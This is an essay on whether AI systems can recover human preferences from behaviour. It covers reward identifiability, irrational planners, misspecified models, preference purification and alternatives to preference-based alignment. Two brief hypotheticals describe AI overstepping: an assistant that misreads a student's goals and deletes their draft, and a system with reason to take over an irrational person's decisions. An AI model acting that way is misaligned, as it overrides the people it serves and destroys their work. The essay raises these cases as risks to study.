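Suppose Dana can only watch television on the following evening, and we assume that television is worth 0 to her whether or not she is fit. Then fitness brings her nothing, so running itself must be worth 1.10 to her. If she actually feels better in front of the television when she is fit, our assumption is wrong and so is our conclusion. We can't detect the mistake from her behaviour, because the reward function we inferred fits that behaviour perfectly.

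A second environment can provide the missing information without an anchor. Suppose running now makes Dana fit only half the time. If she runs for pleasure, she will still go 75 percent of the time. If she runs for fitness, running is now worth only 0.05 more than television (−1 + 1.05), and she will go 51 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, reveals that function up to a constant.

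A second environment doesn't always help. If Dana moves to a street where running is just as effective, we learn nothing. More generally, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it in each environment can produce the same alternative reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the condition that rules this out "value-distinguishing". Even when this condition holds, we have to assume that Dana wants the same things in both places and that we know how she plans.

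### What if the person might be irrational?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how the person plans. They treat behaviour as the result of applying a planner, which may be rational or not, to a reward function. If someone always eats cake, at least three combinations fit:

| Planner | Reward | Behaviour |
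|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | Likes cake | Eats cake |
| Always takes the worst option | Dislikes cake | Eats cake |
| Eats cake regardless of the reward | Indifferent to cake | Eats cake |

Observing choices in more environments doesn't help here. If we start charging for the cake, a rational person who loves it may still buy it, and so will an anti-rational person who hates it and loves money, because the worst choice by one set of values is the best choice by the opposite set.

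Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, suppose an assistant must serve fruit or cake, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Serving the wrong snack could leave the person 2 units worse off. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule gives a better guarantee.

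This resembles the problem with multi-self theories, which can explain any choices if we allow enough selves.

### Does simplicity help?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the wrong combinations of planner and reward function, even though a person who always makes the worst choice sounds needlessly strange. They measure the complexity of a combination by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both parts.

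Running a planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. A program for any combination that fits therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. These combinations come close to that limit, because we need only a few extra lines of code to turn a program for the behaviour into a program for the combination:

- a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything
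- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

A combination we would find reasonable probably needs a longer program, because it has to separate desires from biases in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of each effect like this. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their answers when the questions come in a different order. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine which combination is reasonable, and the program has to contain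 this extra information.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, but their other argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose we take the combination we find reasonable, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse them back before it plans. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. So we can't rely on simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

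Both arguments assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which it takes little code to reverse a sign or find the largest number in a list. We could design a language in which a single character stands for the right combination of planner and reward function, but only if we already knew that combination. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three combinations listed above, but not a mixture that used one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

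### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One example is that people usually do things that are fairly good for them, which rules out the idea that someone who always eats cake hates it. Another is Peysakhovich's assumption that only system 2's rewards count. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few such assumptions, the rest can be learned from data.

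Knowing how someone reaches a decision might also help. In one of their examples, a poker player has a full house, and her opponent can beat her only if he holds a particular pair of tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If we could read the calculations behind the call in her brain, we could tell which goal she had. But we would need to know which brain activity represents her estimate of her chance of winning, and that requires an interpretation too.

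An AI system that influences the person it learns from creates a similar problem. If someone buys a product because of a manipulative advertisement, they may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they wanted. Even a system with accurate information about an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take over their decisions, because doing so could often satisfy those preferences better.

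### Learning someone's biases first

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an AI system could learn the planner from data. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An assistant that attributed the delay to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

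One method from Shah and colleagues starts with tasks where the person's goals are known. From these it learns a planner, which is a model of how the person turns goals into actions, and uses it to infer their goals in other tasks. A second method needs no known goals. It starts with a near-perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the inferred goals together until they fit the person's behaviour. Both methods assume that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

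They tested the methods on 12 simulated people moving through mazes. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The scores below show what share of the maximum reward someone would get if they planned perfectly for the inferred goals, averaged over the six simulated people in each group.

| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
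|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assume noisy but unbiased planning | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting near perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| The same, without that starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Assume near-perfect planning, with exact calculations | 96% | 48% |

The last row shows why Shah and colleagues were disappointed. The other methods used a neural network that could plan only approximately. When people made no random errors, replacing the network with an exact planner helped more than learning people's biases, even though the exact planner ignored those biases. But when people did make random errors, the learned planners did far better than the exact one. Networks that plan more accurately could make learning biases more attractive.

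The fifth row is a practical example of the no-free-lunch result. The version in that row predicted moves in new mazes unusually well. It got 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves right, compared with at most 64 percent for the other methods. Yet someone who pursued the goals it inferred would have got almost none of the available reward. Assuming that people plan fairly well made the inferred goals useful, but it didn't improve the predictions.

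### When a bias is informative

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour, as with the short-sighted driver that Chan and colleagues simulated. They also tested eight kinds of irrational planning in small random environments. Seven of them, at some strength, made the person's goals easier to infer.

In one environment, a person stands near a dangerous hole with two prizes of different value within reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so an observer can't tell from this move which one is larger. An over-optimistic person ignores the danger and heads for the larger prize.

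As with the driver, the observer had to know the person's bias, so the result doesn't help us choose between models that fit the same behaviour.

### What if the model is slightly wrong?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. To adapt their example, suppose someone can set a heating dial anywhere from 0 (coldest) to 1 (hottest), and we see them set it to exactly 1. Using a standard model, we would conclude that they like the room hot. But they actually like it cold, and greatly overrate a minute range of settings around 1. Because that range is so small, the model's probabilities are almost exactly right overall, yet we would infer the opposite of what the person prefers.

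Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because they had to place the quirk exactly where the data were. They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model's error is the average difference between its choice probabilities and the true ones, in the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as we move away from the best reward. Halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the error in the reward. This result requires that an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises doesn't become more likely again as the reward rises further. That condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

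Hong and colleagues found that better models of people's behaviour led to better inferences about their goals. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft, and they often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then mixed it with a near-perfect player to make models of varying accuracy. The closer a model was to the real players, the more accurately the researchers could use it to infer where the players were trying to land. The test was easy in one respect, since they only had to infer a single number.

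Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by their numerical values, although two reward functions with similar values can lead to very different behaviour. Hong and colleagues' encouraging result also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

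Reward shaping helps explain why. Suppose we think Dana's discount factor is 0.91 and infer that running gives her 1,001.10 more reward than television, but that being fit lowers her reward by 1,098.90 the next day. That loss is equivalent to 1,000 today, which leaves running ahead by 1.10. This absurd reward function therefore fits her behaviour. If her discount factor is really 0.90, the loss is equivalent to only 989 today. Running then leads by 12.1, and the same reward function implies that she should run almost every evening. We could rule out such extreme numbers only by assuming something about what people want.

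Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on the error caused by assuming the wrong discount factor, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring when people are patient. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it guarantees only that the model's error is below 67. On the same scale, a model that gives each action a 50% chance has an error of 0.69 when the person always chooses the same one.

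### The unused gym membership

For people who discount hyperbolically, even a correct model may not be enough to separate preferences from mistakes. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. A cost or benefit t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. In advance, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys one. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home.

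Another reward function fits equally well. Suppose the person gets 1 from buying the membership, loses 1 by exercising and gets nothing from the benefits. If they are Naive, meaning they don't foresee their change of plan, buying is still worth 1 when they decide whether to buy, and exercising is still worth −1 at the gym. Going home is worth 0 in both cases. Their choice frequencies are the same under both reward functions, even with logit noise.

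Suppose an assistant tries to correct the person's impatience by using ordinary discounting, with a factor of 0.9 per step. With the original rewards, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the assistant should get the person to exercise. With the alternative rewards, it should let them buy the membership and go home.

The paper proves that this problem arises in nearly every environment where the task must end within a fixed number of steps. Whatever the true reward function is, another one produces the same behaviour but makes a different choice best under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting treat a one-step delay the same way. So even if we know exactly how an impatient person discounts and have unlimited data on their behaviour, we may still not know what they would choose if they were patient.

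### A game for Ana

With unlimited data, we would know Ana's choice frequencies exactly, but not which of her choices are mistakes. We could try to learn her biases from a game with cash prizes, where we can safely assume she prefers more money. Suppose she chooses well a day ahead, but on the spot she favours prizes she can see over equally large ones in a drawer. On the logit scale, visibility adds 1.5 to a prize's value.

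If only the cake is on display when she chooses a snack, and the same bias applies, we should subtract 1.5 from cake's lead of 0.85 and conclude that she prefers fruit by 0.65, even on the spot. If visibility adds only 0.5, cake stays ahead by 0.35. But she may not treat snacks as she treats money. If the sight of cake tempts her more than the sight of cash, we have subtracted too little. We shouldn't have subtracted anything if she chooses cake simply because she is hungry.

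## Is there a stable preference to recover?

If we subtract a bias from Ana's choices, we assume that a preference for fruit or cake remains. Some economists, psychologists and philosophers doubt this. They disagree about three properties that a recovered preference might have. A preference is stable if the person would show it again next month or in a different task, and coherent if it fits a single ranking. It has authority if we have a reason to act on it even when the person chooses something else. The overtrained rat's preference for pressing the lever, for example, is stable but doesn't have much authority.

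### A rational agent inside the person?

Preference purification means treating inconsistent choices as the result of errors, and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on this idea when they argue that "nudges", such as changes in how a cafeteria displays its food, can make people better off by their own judgment. Their standard is the choices people would make with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

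In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) defend their argument that preference purification treats a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes cake when the cafeteria displays cake prominently and fruit when it displays fruit prominently. Psychologists can explain both choices by how Joe's attention affects the weight he gives to pleasure and health. This explanation doesn't assume there is a correct way to divide his attention, so we can't use it to decide which choice was the error. Economists who purify preferences list the flaws that correct reasoning would avoid, but they don't explain how correct reasoning would turn Joe's various concerns into a ranking of the options.

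Correct reasoning might not produce a ranking. Infante and colleagues imagine a man who has Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to every known fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, his choice can depend on which is at the front of the counter without his making a mistake.

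This objection doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. If two companies supply the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has probably made a mistake. We can rank the offers by price without knowing how the customer makes trade-offs, but we can't rank fruit and cake that way.

### Hausman's defence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer if she were fully rational without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) describes Hausman's example of someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. Hausman argues that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Her concern, knowledge and regret are ordinary facts about her that we can discover.

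Unlike many economists, Hausman doesn't equate satisfying someone's preferences with making them better off, since people may have false beliefs or care about others. He thinks that when preferences are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, they are useful evidence of what benefits a person, and that purification lets us use this evidence in more cases.

Infante and colleagues respond by adding details to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. To conclude that he really prefers fruit, we would have to trust his judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. We could ask him which situation shows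 his true self, but his answer might depend on where he was when we asked.

The reply shows that regret is weak evidence when it depends on the situation, but not that it always does. Hausman's conclusion would be much more convincing if Joe regretted the cake while he was still eating it, and again the next time he was hungry.

Beck instead defends purification by defining a person's purified preferences as those they would have if they met requirements of rationality that they endorse, such as transitivity. No process in the brain has to produce these preferences. However, the requirements alone may not single out one ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, reversing any one of these preferences makes the three transitive. We would need some other reason to choose which one to reverse.

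Infante and colleagues accept that economists may adjust people's preferences to fit a model, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really want. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, but wouldn't call it the person's true home. Beck objects that adjusting preferences this way replaces the person's standards with the planner's, which makes the adjusted preferences poor evidence of what is good for that person.

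### Preferences that people construct

In 1990, Tversky and Thaler compared views of preference to baseball umpires. An umpire who calls pitches as he sees them can get one wrong, much as a person might misjudge what they want. Another says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". His view is close to Lichtenstein and Slovic's view that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them.

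Constructed preferences can still look orderly. In a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, students first said whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for each of several goods. Those with above-median numbers then offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the others. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. Later experiments found much weaker effects, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Still, a coherent set of answers is poor evidence that a person had those values before the experiment, because one arbitrary answer can influence all the others in the same direction.

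Bernheim accepts that people often construct their preferences, and regards "true preferences" as a fiction. He thinks people have many separate feelings and concerns, such as enjoyment of a glass of wine and worry about money, and combine them into an overall judgment only when they need one. How much weight they give each one may depend on the situation, even when they understand their options perfectly.

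Bernheim still bases his judgments of welfare on choices. When people choose for themselves, they combine their concerns to pick what benefits them, and an adviser choosing for them has the same purpose. People answering a survey may have a different purpose. In one of his examples, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but takes soda because she has to drive home. Her choice takes the drive into account, which her answer about happiness does not.

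This defence doesn't require a rational agent inside the person, or even a complete ranking of options. But the unambiguous choice relation that Bernheim uses ranks two options only when the person's choices between them don't conflict.

### Do people want to correct their inconsistencies?

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that led the statistician Leonard Savage to contradict his own theory of rational choice. Savage later described them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

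| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage had preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. But tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice, because both gambles in each pair pay the same on them. On the other tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage then decided he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4, and felt he had corrected an error. Switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 would have made him just as consistent, so he couldn't identify the mistaken choice from consistency alone.

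In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people want to correct such choices. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice. Under one rule, if you pick an option from a menu of three, you should also pick it when one of the other two is missing. For each rule, participants could either have a later choice made according to the rule or make it themselves. About 85 percent chose to use the rule. Only about 10 percent did so for "control" rules that required the opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, which suggests that participants weren't just accepting any rule they saw.

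They then made 33 choices between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. For example, someone might pick a 20 percent chance of $10 from a menu that also includes a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 gamble when the $7 gamble is removed. Participants broke a rule 30 percent of the time if they had endorsed it and 24 percent of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

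Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47 percent of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13 percent they dropped the rule and kept their choices. In 37 percent they left the conflict as it was.

These results give purification some support, because people often treated their inconsistent choices as mistakes under a standard they had accepted. But more than a third of the conflicts remained even when people could see them and resolve them without penalty. People also revised their choices within about an hour of making them, so we can't tell whether the revisions would last.

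The support may be limited to the simplest rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the experiment and ran a new one with 451 people that focused on the rule about missing options. They found that people want to follow all the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of them, that rule and transitivity. The other four include the independence rule that Savage had broken. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of more demanding rules even when someone points them out. If so, better explanations might lead more people to revise their choices. But if people understand the violations and don't mind them, we have no reason to correct those choices on their behalf.

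Better explanations could also change the preferences they are meant to reveal. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck limited this risk by using neutral language and including the control rules. Still, on Bernheim's view, someone who chooses after studying a rule is choosing in another frame. The person may understand more in that frame, which is a reason to trust it, but we can't assume that the revised choice was their preference all along.

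### Is a person's attitude to risk stable?

In 2017, the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, and tested 109 of them again six months later. Some measures asked people to describe their willingness to take risks, some were games with real money, and others asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking. Frey and colleagues found a general tendency to take risks, mainly in people's descriptions of themselves. This tendency was highly stable over the six months and was related to the risky things people did. People's choices in the games were less stable and correlated only weakly with their self-descriptions.

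This is awkward for revealed preference, because the stable trait showed up in what people said about themselves rather than in their choices for money. Noise in the games may be part of the reason. If chance accounts for half of the variation in people's scores, the correlation between two sessions will be only about 0.5, even if nobody's preferences have changed. The games may also measure a preference that applies only to particular gambles.

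A stable trait is also much weaker than a stable ranking of options. A high correlation means that the people who were bolder than others in the first session were still bolder in the second. The correlation would be just as high if everyone had become more cautious by the same amount. If we know that Savage was cautious, we can guess that he would like gamble 1, but we can't work out how he should resolve his conflict. The trait's stability also doesn't mean that he should defer to it, since people may have stable biases.

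### Preferences or difficult sums?

An apparent preference about risk might not concern risk. The economist Ryan Oprea reported evidence for this in 2024, using tasks that looked like lotteries but had a guaranteed payoff. Suppose there are 100 boxes, of which 10 contain $25 and the rest are empty. In the lottery, you receive the contents of one box at random. In the "mirror", you receive the average amount per box, which is always $2.50.

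People often value a lottery like this at more than $2.50, and economists usually explain this as people giving too much weight to small probabilities. But Oprea's participants also tended to overvalue the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. Participants who showed such patterns strongly with the mirrors also tended to show them strongly with the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake people make because the options are complicated.

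Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues published a critical comment pointing out that 75 percent of participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions. The remaining participants typically valued the mirrors about correctly, but still showed the familiar patterns in the lotteries. On this reading, many people who overvalued the mirrors were confused about the task, and attitudes to risk explain the behaviour of those who understood it. Oprea has defended the complexity interpretation in a reply.

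Excluding people who made errors doesn't easily settle the dispute. It removes people who misread the instructions, but probably also many who find it hard to value any complicated option, and these are the people Oprea's theory is about. The data from participants who made no errors are good evidence that complexity isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence about how much it contributes for everyone else.

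If Oprea is even partly right, a utility function that fits someone's choices between gambles may partly describe how they cope with difficult sums. It could be stable and coherent, because they may use the same shortcut every time, but it would have little authority as a guide to what they want. Correcting it would be difficult because, although anyone who values the $2.50 mirror at $4 has made a mistake, we don't know what the lottery should be worth to someone who may genuinely dislike or enjoy risk.

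### Are preferences the right target for AI?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences, even when they can infer those preferences accurately. They object that methods such as inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF assume that a person's preferences are fixed, complete and independent of context. When preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean.

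They also argue that a utility function leaves out the reasons for a preference, and that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them all. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine may find neither better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in one should decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it must score one option higher or both the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using ranges or several separate scores, which can leave some pairs of options unranked.

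Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

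On this view, an assistant might ask Ana whether she wants a reminder of Monday's plan, as a considerate human assistant would, instead of estimating how much she really likes fruit. Its authority to remind her would come from an agreement about what assistants should do rather than from a discovery about her preferences. But a good assistant also has to consider what its user wants. If Ana asked it on Monday to hold her to her plan and on Tuesday to ignore that request, the standard would have to specify which request to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda and haven't tested whether people could agree on such details.

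De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, also thinks utility functions leave out too much, but is more optimistic about inferring what people value. He argues that we want many things because of what they lead to, so we can infer some values from others. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. In simplified form, the value of an outcome o is

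V(o) = r(o) + the difference o makes to the expected value of other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Suppose that having flu is worth −50 to Miriam, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 20 to 10 percent. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, it is worth 5 to her. An AI system that knew only this number couldn't predict that she would lose interest if the vaccine stopped working.

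People's reasons may therefore be more stable than their choices. Ana may want both pleasure and good health every day, and an assistant that knew this could suggest a snack that offers both. But when she has to choose between them, the assistant needs to know how much each matters to her, and for people like Joe that depends on the situation. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they only want to because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

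### Stating the value judgments

If the evidence can't settle which preference has authority, economists could at least be open about how they decide. Some now propose that theorists state the value judgments behind their welfare rankings. When a person's choices never depend on the context, several plausible judgments all lead to the same ranking. When they do depend on it, the judgments come apart:

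| Value judgment | Consequence for Ana |
|---|---|
| An option can be better for her only if she chooses it in at least one context | Either fruit or cake could be better |
| One ranking applies in every context | The same snack is always better, but we don't know which |
| Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context | Fruit is usually better when she chooses ahead, and cake when she chooses on the spot |

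Economists who purify preferences assume that one ranking applies in every context, so they must explain which choices are errors. Sugden rejects this assumption and proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. People can value having these opportunities even if they choose inconsistently. A cafeteria that follows this principle would offer both snacks. But the principle does little for people who know they have a problem with self-control, or whose choices depend on marketing tricks they don't know about.

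Combining the rankings from different contexts still requires a value judgment. If we treat each context as a voter, the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections applies. With three or more options, no rule can always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair using only the rankings of that pair, and prevent any one context from always determining the result. The theorem doesn't apply to Ana because she has only two snacks, but her two contexts still disagree.

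One proposed compromise, called consumer autonomy, is to defer to a person's choice only if they know about any influences on it that don't bear on what is good for them. Knowing about an influence isn't always enough, because someone may know that an advertisement affects them and wish it didn't. On this view, we should make people aware of such influences instead of guessing what they would have chosen without them.

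We could therefore tell Ana that she chooses cake much more often when it is in front of her. If she is surprised and changes her mind, her earlier choices deserve less weight. But she may already know this and be equally happy with her plan on Monday and her cake on Tuesday. An assistant that has to order Tuesday's snack on Monday would then have two informed judgments about the same snack, neither of them mistaken.
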